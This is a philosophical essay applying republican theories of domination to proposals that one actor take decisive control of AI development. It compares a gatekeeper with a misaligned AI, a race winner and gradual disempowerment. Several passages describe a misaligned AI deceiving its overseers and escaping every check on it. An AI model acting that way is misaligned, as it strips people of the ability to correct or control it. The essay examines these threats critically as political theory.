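In *On Rainer Forst's Kantian Republicanism*, Pettit (2024) accepts that each person is owed respect as an equal, and replies that respect can be a good as well as a right. He considers it the most prominent good that people can give one another. Respecting someone means refusing to mistreat her across a wide range of circumstances, including when mistreating her would be convenient. Someone who would mistreat her whenever that produced more good overall does not respect her. Pettit concludes that treating respect as a good comes close to treating it as a right, except that other goods may sometimes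 override it, and he asks why this should be a problem. Even a right might give way to avoid what Nozick called a "catastrophic moral horror", for example if killing one person were the only way to save millions.

The reply considerably narrows the dispute for ordinary politics. It also moves Pettit away from Lovett's sum, since an actor who respects people in this robust way cannot decide how to treat them by adding up domination-years. McBride goes further, holding that Pettit's republicanism already relies on equal respect as an absolute constraint. He adds that Kantians could adopt the eyeball test without accepting Pettit's consequentialism. But the argument for decisive action concerns the extreme cases where Pettit would allow an override, so his agreement with Forst about everything else does not settle whether that argument succeeds.

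### Ripstein on having no master

Arthur Ripstein's *Force and Freedom* (2009) reconstructs Kant's legal and political philosophy. It begins with the only right Kant thought people have simply by being human, "independence from being constrained by another's choice", so far as this is compatible with the same independence for everyone else. Ripstein reads this as a right to non-domination, and Forst endorses that reading.

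For Ripstein, people are free when they are their own masters, meaning that no one else decides which purposes they pursue. This is different from having many options or a good life. A shopkeeper whose customers all leave for a better shop across the road has worse prospects, but her competitor has not become her master. If the competitor took over her accounts without permission, he would wrong her even if he made her rich, because he would be using her affairs for purposes she had not chosen.

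Independence in this sense is a relation between people, so Ripstein does not treat it as something a government should maximize. Coercion is rightful when it upholds everyone's equal independence, as when it stops a kidnapper. Kant described such coercion as hindering a hindrance to freedom. Benefits alone do not justify coercion. On this view, a gatekeeper that reduced the intensity of everyone's domination from 0.6 to 0.2 would still have made itself their master, and they could still justifiably complain about that.

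### Why not prefer less domination?

Nozick acknowledged that if violating rights is so bad, it seems irrational to refuse to commit one violation that would prevent many. Republicans face the same challenge about domination.

Nozick answered that people lead separate lives. No larger being bears one person's loss and enjoys another's gain, so sacrificing one person for others simply uses that person. McBride thinks Pettit escapes this objection because he promotes the freedom of distinct individuals instead of a sum of welfare. The objection may not apply to Pettit's requirement of equal status, but it does apply to Lovett's sum, which could favour enslaving five people to make ninety-five slightly freer.

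The separateness of persons provides a weaker objection to a gatekeeper that would leave every person less dominated than before, because nobody would lose for the sake of anyone else. Forst and Ripstein can still object that the gatekeeper decided for everyone without authority from anyone, so their account of the constraint is better for this case.

Frances Kamm and Thomas Nagel developed another answer, which appeals to the status that people have under different moral rules. Nobody is inviolable if a person may be violated whenever this reduces the total number of violations, but if doing so is wrong, everyone is inviolable, including those whom other wrongdoers go on to violate. Similarly, on the goal reading of non-domination, people are entitled to independence only while somebody's calculation favours it, which is uncomfortably close to having it with a master's permission.

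Shelly Kagan objected that people might equally value the status of being worth saving, which a constraint lowers. Republicans face a more particular difficulty, because inviolability concerns what others are morally permitted to do, while republicans care about what others have the power to do. If an actor refuses to take control and a dictator enslaves a country as a result, its people lose their freedom even though they keep their moral status.

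I think the constraint therefore cannot rest on the value of non-domination alone.

Treating non-domination as a constraint also requires distinguishing what an actor owes each person it deals with from what it has reason to want for the world. A developer can want as little domination as possible and still owe it to each person not to become her master. This position is reasonable, though it is easier to hold when the consequences of refusing would be less than catastrophic.

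### Kolodny's alternative: subordination

Niko Kolodny argues in *The Pecking Order* (2023) that what is wrong with slavery and caste is subordination, which means standing below another person in a social hierarchy. He thinks republicans have misdescribed this wrong. People can be subordinate because someone has power over them, because they have less power than others, or because others receive more regard for no good reason. In each case, the stronger party must exercise or welcome the inequality, or the weaker must submit to it. Subordination is less objectionable if it is "tempered", for example by being brief, limited in scope or easy to escape.

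Kolodny also raises an objection like Dowding's, that some possible coalition always dominates everyone. This would defeat the constraint reading, since nobody could comply with a ban on something that every group does merely by existing. In his 2026 reply, Pettit counts only an existing agent's ability to interfere as domination, not the possibility that such an agent might come into existence. He borrows Lovett's example of drivers, who jointly avoid collisions by following the rules of the road but have no shared plan by which they could jointly attack cyclists.

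Pettit thinks goodwill marks the deepest difference between the two ideals. In Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, Torvald has power over his wife, Nora. If he were entirely well disposed and regretted having this power, he might no longer subordinate her, but he would still dominate her until the law changed.

If a gatekeeper treats all outsiders alike, no outsider ranks below another, but on Kolodny's view they could still all rank below the individuals who run it. He holds that an organisation cannot itself be anyone's superior, but its officials can. Officials avoid being superiors if impersonal reasons justify and guide their power, their decisions bind them too, and they answer to people who have an equal opportunity to influence them. A gatekeeper that exempted its own laboratory from the ban would fail the requirement that decisions bind the officials who make them. One that obeyed its own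 ban and gave public reasons would come closer to meeting the conditions, especially since Kolodny leaves open whether equal influence is necessary.

Equal treatment achieves less on Pettit's view. He divides a state's possible domination into three powers: holding people within its jurisdiction by force, discriminating among them, and choosing as it likes which uniform laws to impose. Equal treatment removes only the power to discriminate, and only if somebody can compel the gatekeeper to keep treating people equally. The gatekeeper could still choose whatever uniform rules it liked, and it would have forced people into its jurisdiction. Pettit does not blame existing states for everyone having to live under some state, but he says an invading state can be blamed for forcing people under its rule. A gatekeeper that extended its control abroad would resemble an invading state.

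He proposes a "tough-luck test" for whether people have enough control. People who dislike a decision should have good reason to think they were merely unlucky under a fair system, whatever the authorities felt about them. A researcher whose project was closed would have no good reason to think this if the system consisted of the gatekeeper's own judgement.

Kolodny holds that only natural persons can subordinate others. This oddly implies that the executives of a human gatekeeper could subordinate humanity, but a misaligned AI that ruled everyone could not. Kolodny accepts that subjection to an alien power may be objectionable in its own right, so he need not prefer the AI. But to explain what is wrong with its rule, he would need something close to the republican complaint he set out to replace.

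### Absolute bar, priority rule or catastrophe exception

How far the constraint limits decisive action depends on how strict it is.

If the constraint is absolute, no actor may become a gatekeeper, even to prevent the certain death of everyone. A developer could still publish its safety research, press governments for a treaty and refuse to build dangerous systems. Nozick largely left open whether his constraints may be broken to prevent a catastrophe. The most plausible defence of an absolute constraint is the practical one that no actor is ever certain of the catastrophe, and those who feel certain are often wrong.

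Under a priority rule, no gain in wealth, health or safety justifies an increase in domination. If the rule gives priority to each actor's duty not to dominate, it is as strict here as the absolute bar. If it gives priority to keeping total domination low, an actor could take control to keep out a dictator, because that would reduce the total. Perversely, the actor could not do the same to prevent extinction, a worse disaster, because the dead are not dominated and taking control would therefore raise the total.

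The remaining option is a constraint that may be broken to prevent a catastrophe. This fits most people's judgements better, but what it permits depends on how one states the exception. Suppose the exception covers any act that saves 100 million lives in expectation. With eight billion people at risk, an actor need only believe that its act would lower the probability of extinction by 1.25 percentage points. Anyone frightened of AI could meet that standard. Suppose instead that the exception applies only if the catastrophe is more likely than not and no less dominating act would prevent it. The same actor would then have no case if it thought the risk was 10 per cent or that a treaty might work.

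The stricter version is closer to Pettit's example, in which killing is the only way to save the millions. His example also involves a single act, but a gatekeeper would need the exception to apply for as long as it held power. It would therefore have to show that the catastrophe still threatened and that no shared authority could take over the work.

On the constraint reading, a gatekeeper that dominates people overrides a claim they have against it, even when the exception applies. It therefore owes them an account of what it did, compensation where possible, and an end to its power as soon as the danger allows. On the goal reading, people have no complaint about how the gatekeeper treated them if it minimized domination.

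### Compelling others to enter public law

Kant's ideas support the strictest versions of the constraint, but he also argues for using force to create a common authority in the *Doctrine of Right*, the first part of *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797).

Where there is no public law, each person must act on her own judgement of what is right. Ripstein identifies three defects here. Nobody can bind others by a private decision, nobody has assurance that others will respect her rights, and nobody has authority to settle how general principles apply to a disputed case. These defects would remain even if everyone meant well, because each person's security would depend on what her neighbours happened to decide. This is why Kant thinks that people who insist on staying in this condition do wrong.

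In section 8 he argues that people can possess things securely only under a public authority, and that anyone who claims a possession may therefore compel those who dispute it to enter a civil constitution with him. In section 42 he generalises the duty: people who cannot avoid living side by side must leave the state of nature for a condition governed by law. Both the person who compels and the person compelled become subject to the same law, so the second does not become a subject of the first.

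The argument applies naturally to AI. No common authority decides which projects are safe enough, so every developer imposes its own judgement of acceptable risk on everybody else. An AI built in one country could affect people in all the others, so people cannot avoid each other by living in different countries. A developer that refuses any common regulation is therefore in a poor position to complain that others are violating its independence.

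It is less clear that the argument supports a gatekeeper. Section 8 permits everyone equally to compel others to enter a civil condition with them. Rival laboratories may therefore compel one another to enter one, but none acquires a right to rule the others. Kant also insists that a single private will cannot make law for everyone, because only a will that unites them all can do so. A company that decided which of its competitors' projects were dangerous would be acting as legislator and judge in its own case, with all the defects of the state of nature and more power than any other party.

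A gatekeeper's defenders can reply that states usually began in conquest. Kant agrees in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), where he expects lawful conditions to begin with force. He also holds that subjects must obey an established government however it came to power. Elsewhere he distinguishes despotism, which has law and force without freedom, from barbarism, which has force alone. A gatekeeper that published fixed rules and had independent courts apply them might count as a despotism, and a Kantian would have some reason to obey it and reform it. A gatekeeper that decided case by case would be closer to barbarism. The reply about conquest therefore gives some support to a gatekeeper that governs by law, even if nobody authorized it to begin.

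Kant places two further limits on it. He denies that states may compel one another to join a common state, because each already has a lawful constitution internally, and he recommends a voluntary federation instead. On this view, a government could force its own laboratories to accept regulation, but a gatekeeper could not force other governments to accept it. Kant also denies that Europeans may found colonies by force to bring other peoples under civil law, because this uses a good end to excuse unjust means. The comparison is imperfect, since the settlers could have stayed at home and nobody can keep out of range of a dangerous AI, but the colonists also claimed to be bringing law to people who had not asked for it.

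The Kantian argument therefore best justifies using force to establish an authority that the founder shares with others and must itself obey. It might cover an actor that used its lead in AI to bring governments into such a body and then submitted to it. That actor would stop being a gatekeeper once it submitted, but until then everyone would be relying on its judgement about when to hand over power.

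### Defending others against a would-be dominator

Force used to stop someone from dominating others may not violate the constraint. A bystander who pulls a kidnapper away from his victim interferes with the kidnapper but takes nothing from him that he was entitled to keep. Pettit's account supports the same conclusion, because a choice counts as a basic liberty only if everyone can exercise it at the same time, and people cannot all dominate one another. If a company is about to use an AI system to seize control of a country, shutting the system down looks like defence of others.

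Defensive force is justified only if the threat is real and reasonably close, the force is necessary to stop it, and the harm is proportionate. The first condition is hard to meet early in an AI race. Pettit holds that people have reason to fear that a dominating agent might emerge, in proportion to how likely that is, but that the agent does not dominate them until it emerges. A rival laboratory with a promising research programme is a possible dominator, as are many other organisations. Attacking it would be a preventive strike, and any laboratory's rivals could use the same reasoning to attack it first.

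The rival's motives may matter less than its conduct. Its staff might be racing only because they fear someone worse, and they might sincerely believe their system is safe. Many philosophers think it is still permissible to stop an innocent person who endangers others, though this requires more restraint than stopping an aggressor. Disabling the system would be easier to justify than killing its engineers.

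Defence may impose burdens mainly on those who pose the threat. It may also have limited side effects on others, as when closing a data centre interrupts the business of customers who had no part in the dangerous project, but this does not justify holding lasting power over them. Shutting down one dangerous project could be defence, but the gatekeeper's monitoring and its standing power to overrule governments would fall mostly on people and states that had threatened nobody. The right to defend these bystanders against a dominator does not include a right to dominate them.

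## Whether a gatekeeper's good intentions reduce domination

The case for decisive action is easiest to accept if the actor is conscientious and would use its power for little besides preventing disaster. Republicans reply that people who have a master are dominated even if the master is kind. If they are right, good intentions are the weakest part of the case for a gatekeeper. But their reply also seems to imply that a saint and a tyrant with the same power make people equally unfree, which some philosophers of freedom think cannot be true.

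### Sparrow on friendly AI

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that if people were lucky, computers that had taken control might keep them as pets. Many people who fear a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans in almost every field, have focused on making it friendly, so that it keeps serving human interests or at least considers them. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that people would be slaves even to a friendly superintelligence.

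His argument relies mainly on Pettit's definition of domination. By hypothesis, a superintelligence could interfere in anyone's choices and nobody could stop it. Making it friendly changes how it would use that power but doesn't reduce the power.

Someone might object that power is uncontrolled only if it can ignore people's interests, and that a friendly AI would always serve those interests. Sparrow answers that a benevolent dictator also interferes only for people's good. Power is compatible with freedom only if people can resist it when they think it has stopped serving them.

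The AI might instead ask people what they want and then carry it out, as an executive does for a legislature. Sparrow thinks this meets only half of the republican requirement that power be "hostage to reason". Those who hold power must justify what they do in terms people accept, and people must be able to stop them if the justification fails. Citizens can overthrow a government as a last resort, but writers on superintelligence generally assume that it could defeat any attempt to restrain it, so it would consult people only as long as it chose to.

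Sparrow's hardest case is an AI that is certain never to turn against people, because it was friendly from the start and never wants to change. He admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits, but he distinguishes an AI that will never want to harm people from one that cannot want to. He concludes that people are still subject to the AI's will if it could harm them should it ever want to. Their freedom would be safe only if its design made such a desire impossible. He doubts that anyone could impose that design on a superintelligence, or that a machine with such fixed desires would be an agent at all. Fixing its desires would also be dangerous, because its idea of people's interests might differ from theirs and nobody could correct it.

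Sparrow concludes that anyone who takes the prospect of superintelligence seriously should reconsider whether to do AI research. He allows that in some circumstances people should perhaps agree to become an AI's pets, provided they recognise this as a threat and not a promise. The concession matters because defenders of a gatekeeper claim to be in such circumstances, where every alternative is worse.

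### Luck's reply

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people but denies that this is always bad. He compares building one to boarding a plane. Most people fly despite a small risk of crashing because the best outcome is a safe arrival. If the best outcome were a hijacking that everyone survived, they could refuse to board whatever the odds, assuming their other options were no worse. Sparrow's argument implies that AI research is like the second flight.

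Luck restates the argument in three steps. People should want to be free. If so, they should not want anything to dominate them. If they should not want anything to dominate them, they should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Luck then puts God in place of the AI. The comparison requires only that God have at least as much power, knowledge and goodness as the AI, and Luck leaves open whether God ever intervenes in the world. Sparrow's objections apply to God too. God's goodness gives people no control over what God does, they cannot remove God from power, and they cannot look God in the eye as equals. A perfectly good God also cannot want to act wrongly, yet few people conclude that God is not an agent, so perhaps an AI with fixed desires could be an agent too. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should therefore hope that God does not exist. People who hope that God exists,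 whether or not they believe it, must reject one of the argument's three steps, and Luck suggests rejecting the first.

A determined republican could accept the conclusion about God. The parallel also has a weakness. Luck borrows a conception of God from the philosopher Richard Swinburne, who argues that God's goodness follows from his other attributes. An omniscient being knows which action is best, and no irrational influence can keep a perfectly free being from doing it. Such a God is close to the AI that Sparrow exempts, one that could not want to harm people, so someone can hope for this God without being committed to welcoming a powerful agent that merely happens to be good.

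Luck's other argument compares two futures. In both, people use a friendly superintelligence to develop technologies that transform them, become decadent, and decide to attack every alien civilisation that has a superintelligence or is close to building one. In the first future, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the second, the AI can act against human interests, and it stops the attack. Luck judges the second future better even though the AI dominates people in it. He infers that people should want "optimal" freedom, which is as much freedom as they can have while leaving room for a dominator that would interfere only when that was right.

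Most people would agree with Luck about which future is better, and republicans can too without changing their view of freedom. In the first future, humanity dominates or kills everyone else. On the goal reading, the second is better because it contains less domination, and the people the AI restrains lose only the ability to attack others, which was never a basic liberty.

Luck also stipulates that the AI intervenes only when it should. We can add a third future, in which an AI with the same power mistakes a harmless programme of space exploration for an invasion and stops it for ever. The people it stopped could not correct the mistake. Republicans object to the power that makes both outcomes possible, so they would not judge that power only by the future in which the AI uses it well.

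Luck is not confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of dominator. He claims only that, if it were, the loss of freedom would not be what made its existence bad. In a two-page response, *There is no "AI" in "Freedom" or in "God"*, Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024) object that this approach is highly problematic if people understand how a superintelligence works, and even more so if they do not. Their objection bears on Luck's proposal because it requires a judgement that the dominator is of the right kind. People have little basis for that judgement if they do not understand the AI. If they do, they may have good grounds to trust it, but understanding its motives would not enable them to restrain it if those motives changed.

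### A human gatekeeper

Sparrow's argument applies almost unchanged to a human gatekeeper, because it depends on how much power an agent has and not on whether the agent is a human or a machine. The main difference is that a human organisation is easier to resist, because it needs engineers, guards and suppliers who might refuse its orders, and foreign governments might manage to defy it. Such resistance limits the gatekeeper's power, but it reduces domination much less if only insiders can organise it, because the gatekeeper then answers to its staff and everyone else is subject to the uncontrolled power of both. If AI systems did most of the work of the engineers and guards, the gatekeeper would need fewer people's cooperation and would come closer to the superintelligence that Sparrow describes.

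Luck's defence is much less convincing when applied to people. No human being is good by nature as Swinburne's God is, and a gatekeeper would not know better than other people what was good for them. The founders of a gatekeeper organisation might be admirable, but they could not fix the desires of their successors thirty years later.

People can judge a human gatekeeper's motives from long experience of how humans behave, whereas an AI's motives may be entirely unfamiliar. This makes trusting a human gatekeeper more reasonable, but on the republican view, a gatekeeper who can be trusted to use power well still dominates others by holding it.

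Sparrow's distinction between an agent that will not do something and one that cannot is more useful when applied to a human gatekeeper than to a superintelligence, because other people could limit what a human gatekeeper could do. Suppose the gatekeeper's equipment could only shut down very large training runs, and several governments held the only means of changing this. A later leader with worse intentions still could not use the equipment against journalists or political opponents. Even a sincere oath never to abuse much wider powers would not give people that protection.

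Pettit illustrates the point with an employer who could dismiss staff for speaking for or against the government but lets them say what they like at election time. Pettit calls this latitude, not liberty, because the employer still ultimately decides what they may say. The staff of a small AI company would be in the same position if the gatekeeper examined their project, found it harmless and allowed it to continue.

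### Holding power and using it

When comparing a gatekeeper with its alternatives, it is easy to confuse the probability that an agent will gain uncontrolled power over people with the probability that it will use that power.

Suppose one company has a 10 per cent chance of gaining power that would dominate everyone at an intensity of 0.6, and would certainly abuse that power if it gained it. A second company already has the same power but has only a 10 per cent chance of ever abusing it. The expected amount of abuse is the same in both cases, but expected domination per person per year is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for the first company and 0.6 for the second.

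The formula for expected domination uses pₛ to give less weight to masters who may never appear. But once an agent has power in some course of events, the intensity dᵢₜ is not reduced by the chance that the agent will leave people alone.

There is a good reason to treat the two companies differently. The first might gain power and become people's master, but it probably won't. The second is already the master of the people under it, and they are uncertain only about how it will behave. On Pettit's view, too, a possible dominator does not dominate anyone until it exists.

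This gives republicans a reason to judge a gatekeeper more harshly than many of its supporters would expect. Once decisive action has succeeded, they must count the gatekeeper's power in full but discount the power a rival might have gained by winning the race, because the rival's power is only a possibility.

An actor could exploit the distinction if the discount covered any reason it might not gain power. Imagine a developer that could take control of AI worldwide tomorrow but has decided against it. Its probability of gaining power is low only because of that decision, so other people already depend on its will, as they would depend on Pettit's doorkeeper. If the discount covered such decisions, a slave owner who locked away his whip but kept the key would count as having freed his slaves. The discount should therefore cover only obstacles that would stop an agent whatever it wanted, such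 as rivals strong enough to resist it or the failure of its technology.

Ignorance can be an obstacle of this kind. Pettit argues that an agent must know about its resources to dominate anyone with them, because someone who does not know that he could interfere is strictly unable to. A laboratory whose system could disable all its rivals would therefore not dominate them until it discovered this, but it would from then on, even if the discovery horrified its staff.

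### Carter and Kramer on the likelihood of interference

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reject the republican view that people are unfree whenever someone has power over them, however unlikely that person is to use it. In the doctoral thesis *The Republican Dilemma*, Moen (2020) examines this dispute and asks whether the two sides ever rank cases differently.

Carter and Kramer defend pure negative freedom, the view that a person is unfree to do something only if somebody else prevents her from doing it, or would prevent her if she tried. Someone in a room with an open door is unfree to leave if another person would lock the door as soon as she got up. The theory therefore covers some uses of power that never take place.

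They also measure a person's overall freedom, which depends on the combinations of actions open to her. If an employee's boss will sack her for criticising the government, she can criticise it or keep her job, but not both. The more likely he is to carry out the threat, the more freedom she loses, and if he never would, she loses almost none. This explains why slaves and badly protected workers are usually very unfree without treating power itself as the cause.

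Kramer's best-known example against the republicans is a gentle giant who lives near a village and is strong enough to rule it as a tyrant, but who detests company and keeps to his cave. The villagers know this and are not afraid of him. Kramer considers the probability of interference effectively zero and concludes that the giant does not significantly reduce anyone's freedom, although he is a dominator by Pettit's criteria. Skinner replies that the whole village is enslaved if the giant could interfere at will and with impunity.

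Pettit replies that if people became freer whenever interference became less likely, a slave could make himself freer by ingratiating himself with his master. Pettit finds this absurd because the flattery only shows how dependent the slave is.

Carter and Kramer can answer most of this. In Kramer's example, a bully called Barry won't let Ernest eat an apple until Ernest humiliates himself in front of him. Ernest could always have eaten the apple after grovelling, so grovelling gives him no new freedom. Barry has taken away every combination of options in which Ernest eats the apple and keeps his dignity, and grovelling does not restore them. Moen thinks this answer succeeds. On Carter and Kramer's view, as on Pettit's, ingratiation does not make people freer.

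The ingratiation argument also doesn't cover a master who wants no flattery. Moen considers a slave whose owner lets him do as he pleases however he behaves. The slave still lacks some legal freedoms, such as voting, but he might be able to do more overall than a citizen in severe poverty. Pettit can call him unfree only by insisting that the master's power alone makes him so, which Carter and Kramer dispute.

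Moen concludes that Pettit's theory and that of Carter and Kramer would in practice lead to the same judgments about people's freedom, as Carter maintains. This is because Pettit requires that interference carry a serious risk of punishment and that people be secure enough to pass the eyeball test. He does not demand protection against every possible interference, which would be impossible. The villagers have no good reason to fear the giant, so they seem to pass the test already. Institutions built to restrain him would limit what he and the villagers could do without making them any more secure. Republicans could still insist on such institutions to maintain their disagreement with Carter and Kramer, but Moen argues that an ideal this demanding would require the state to shape citizens' preferences too much for a society with many different ways of life.

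The objection is serious for Pettit but has limited importance for AI. The giant can leave everyone alone because he doesn't need to do anything. A gatekeeper has to watch laboratories and close projects, and governments and companies would adapt their behaviour to keep its goodwill. Carter and Kramer would also count all this as a loss of freedom. They would disagree with Pettit about powers the gatekeeper was very unlikely to use, such as the power to silence its critics.

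Someone who wants good intentions to count in a gatekeeper's favour could side with Carter and Kramer. This is a respectable position, but it gives up the republican argument for decisive action, because they would also have to judge every other possible ruler by what it was likely to do. For example, a race winner that would probably leave most people alone would seem less of a threat to freedom.

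### Two gatekeepers with equal power

If Pettit is right, two gatekeepers with the same power receive the same domination score, however different their characters. Suppose each dominates eight billion people at an intensity of 0.4 for ten years. Each scores 8 billion × 0.4 × 10 = 32 billion domination-years, even if one has a 1 per cent chance of abusing its power and the other 50 per cent.

According to Moen, Pettit concedes that people's domination is worse if interference is more likely. Taken literally, this concession complicates the result, because the better gatekeeper could then have a lower intensity, perhaps 0.3, and a total of 24 billion.

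The concession fits the rest of Pettit's theory better if it matters why interference is unlikely. The threat of prison deters even someone who wants to interfere, whereas a master's kindness protects people only until he changes his mind. If kindness reduced the intensity of domination, so would flattery that made the master kinder, and Pettit would have to accept a version of the conclusion he finds absurd. It is therefore reasonable to treat domination as less intense when law, technical limits or other people's resistance make interference harder, but not when interference is unlikely only because of the gatekeeper's will. A republican who rejected this interpretation would hold that a gatekeeper's good character reduces domination but never eliminates it.

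### What good character can still change

People still have reason to care who becomes gatekeeper, even if a good gatekeeper and a bad one score equally on domination. A good one would arrest fewer people unjustly, kill fewer by mistake and leave most people more contented. These are gains in welfare and in respect for other rights rather than in freedom, but republicans can value them, and they may be large enough to decide which gatekeeper to prefer.

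Good character can also reduce domination itself by making the gatekeeper more likely to give up power. Someone who wanted people to be free might dismantle the monitoring system after ten years, or hand it to an international body that could refuse orders. The years after that would contain less domination or none. This is consistent with the rule against discounting domination for good behaviour, because a gatekeeper who behaves well still has the power until they give it up.

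Benevolence does not reduce domination while a gatekeeper rules, but it could greatly reduce the total by shortening that rule. Suppose a public-spirited gatekeeper has a 10 per cent chance of giving up power in any year, and an ambitious one has a 1 per cent chance. On average, the first would rule for about 10 years and the second for about 100. With eight billion people dominated at an intensity of 0.4, the expected totals are 32 billion and 320 billion domination-years, a tenfold difference.

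Much of this advantage disappears if nobody can be sure of the gatekeeper's character. If the gatekeeper is equally likely to be public-spirited or ambitious, its expected rule is 55 years and the expected total is 176 billion. Even if people are 90 per cent confident that it is public-spirited, the total is about 61 billion, nearly twice what it would be if they were certain, because the small chance of a very long rule adds so much. An ambitious candidate also has a strong reason to seem public-spirited beforehand.

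Wanting to do good is also different from being willing to give up power. A gatekeeper that cares deeply about preventing catastrophe, and believes it can do so better than anyone else, has a reason to stay in control for as long as it sees any danger. A less devoted one might lose interest and leave. Domination ends sooner if the gatekeeper is ready to give up power even when it expects to use it well. That trait is much narrower than benevolence, and it may be hard to combine with the confidence needed to take control of AI on everyone's behalf.

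The gatekeeper must also be unable to reverse a handover at will. An organisation that announced its retirement but kept the passwords would still dominate others, as a slave owner does even when he leaves his whip unused. Once the gatekeeper has really given up its power, its intentions no longer matter. Good character can therefore end domination, but only by leading the gatekeeper to accept an arrangement that doesn't depend on its character.

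A gatekeeper's benevolence therefore matters to the comparison if it helps predict how long the gatekeeper will rule, but that prediction needs evidence. Treating people well while in power is poor evidence, because a ruler who intends to stay forever may also do so. It would be better evidence if the gatekeeper had already given up some power when keeping it would have been useful.

### Domination that nobody can avoid

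Luck uses parenthood to show that some domination is acceptable. He draws on Gheaus's *Child-rearing With Minimal Domination* (2020), which examines a relationship where republicans can reduce domination but cannot remove it without an unacceptable loss. Young children need adults to take continuous responsibility for them, and cannot leave those adults without suffering great harm. Supervising parents closely enough to rule out every misuse of their power would destroy the intimacy that children also need.

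Gheaus argues that republicans can accept only the minimum of uncontrolled power needed to protect children's interests, even when parents are loving, and that parents today have much more. They can, for instance, refuse vaccinations that would benefit a child or shut out other adults who could form a valuable relationship with her. Gheaus would divide the power among several people, with compulsory early day care and a secular form of godparenting that gave every child lasting ties to adults outside the family.

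She argues that a child is usually better off with very bad parents than with nobody to raise them, but that this does not justify every power parents might hold. Roman fathers had the power of life and death over their children, and republicans can condemn that power even though a Roman child would have been worse off alone. Similarly, a gatekeeper cannot justify all its powers by showing that people would be worse off under a misaligned AI. It would have to show that each power was necessary and could not be divided among several holders.

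Gheaus also considers licensing parents so that only the best people raise children. Republicans have good reason in principle to support this, but she points out that experts keep changing their minds about what good parenting is, so a reliable test seems unlikely. Choosing a gatekeeper for its character would be at least as difficult, because there would be no earlier gatekeepers to learn from.

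The analogy with parents fails for adults mainly because domination means something different for them than for children. Gheaus asks whether power over children tracks their interests, because young children lack the authority to decide how adults should use that power. Adults do have this authority, so they can be dominated even by someone who serves their interests perfectly if they have no control over what he does. A gatekeeper could therefore meet the standard for children and still dominate everyone by the standard for adults.

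Children also grow up, and Gheaus requires that they gain more freedom of choice as they become able to use it. A good upbringing makes the parents' power unnecessary. A gatekeeper's subjects would not outgrow its power in this way, because they are competent from the start, and without practice they might become less able to govern AI themselves.

Luck acknowledges that benevolent domination may be permissible for children but not for adults. He notes that someone could argue that humanity stands to a superintelligence as children stand to their parents, though he does not argue this himself. The argument would not apply to a human gatekeeper, because its leaders would be no more mature than the people they ruled. Adults would need a gatekeeper because they had failed to agree on how to control a dangerous technology, and unlike small children, they might still be able to solve that problem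 themselves.

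## Comparing the gatekeeper with a misaligned AI, a race winner and an authoritarian state

A gatekeeper would dominate people however well it behaved, so on the goal reading its defenders must show that people would suffer more domination without it. They usually have three dangers in mind: a misaligned AI, a company or state that wins the AI race, and an authoritarian government with advanced AI. These powers differ in who holds them, whom they can control, which choices they can interfere with, what checks on them remain, how long they last and how likely they are to arise.

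### Whether a misaligned AI can be a master

Most republicans hold that only agents can dominate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lovett's recent account requires an agent to have a general ability to act intentionally on its beliefs and desires. A misaligned AI of the kind people fear would seem to have this ability, since it would track its surroundings, pursue aims and change its plans when someone got in the way. The condition does not include consciousness, and republicans already accept companies and governments as agents.

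Many AI systems do not themselves dominate people. The encyclopedia describes warehouse and delivery workers who cannot contest the workloads and hours that an algorithm sets for them. The firm could change the software or switch it off, so a republican would normally say that the firm dominates the workers through it. If a misaligned AI had escaped its makers' control, people would be subject to the AI's own aims rather than a firm's.

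Lovett's older, stricter definition of domination requires a social relationship, so it is still hard to apply to an AI that takes no notice of people. But an AI that needed human labour, or expected human resistance, would have to respond to what people did, and so could dominate them even on this definition.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost 2026) explains why few checks on such an AI would survive. Legislators may be unable to follow all of a central bank's reasoning, but they can still question its governor, compare inflation with the target and appoint somebody else. One check can work when another fails. But if the governing power is far more capable than its overseers, the checks fail together, because they all depend on the overseers' ability to judge that power's performance for themselves.

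Rost writes about a superintelligence that at least tries to carry out a limited mandate. A misaligned AI would also have a motive to deceive its overseers. It could reach everyone and every choice, nobody could leave, and it would not age. An intensity of 1 reasonably represents this.

### Losing influence with no single master

People could also lose control without any AI seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states serve human interests because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people in order to work. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Firms therefore have to hire people and sell them things they want.

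If AI took over most work, wages would shrink and people would have less to spend, so firms would have less reason to serve them. A company that kept humans in charge of its decisions would lose business to one that didn't. People could lose control this way even if nobody wanted them to and each AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

Trying to fix one part of the system can weaken another. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income. People can buy what they need, but they depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call the milder result relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer than they are now but have less and less say over what happens. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs.

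People disagree about how convincing such scenarios are. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) critiques two of them and points out that both assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people gradually lose influence. Governments or voters might interrupt this process. Kulveit and colleagues think this would be hard, because the companies gaining from automation could spend their new wealth influencing politics and public opinion.

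Whether this gradual loss is domination depends on whether domination needs a dominator. Lovett holds that "to be dominated is to have a master". *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents, with no single agent bringing about one defining event. On the standard republican view, such a process might be a disaster without being domination.

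But masters could appear along the way. A state that paid everyone's income and had automated its police would have uncontrolled power over its citizens, even if nobody had planned it. Domination requires an agent that holds such power, but the agent need not have schemed to get it. The standard view therefore covers much of what Kulveit and colleagues describe, but not the case where competition among thousands of AI-run firms prices people out of food and housing and no single firm could have prevented it.

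Theories of structural domination try to cover that case. Nineteenth-century labour republicans complained that workers could leave any particular boss but still had to work for one, because other people owned the land and the tools. The political theorist William Clare Roberts finds a related idea in Marx, that market forces compel producers to maximize profit or go out of business, and that producers can contest these forces only by competing harder. A manager who wants to keep her human staff but would go bankrupt if she did is in much the same position.

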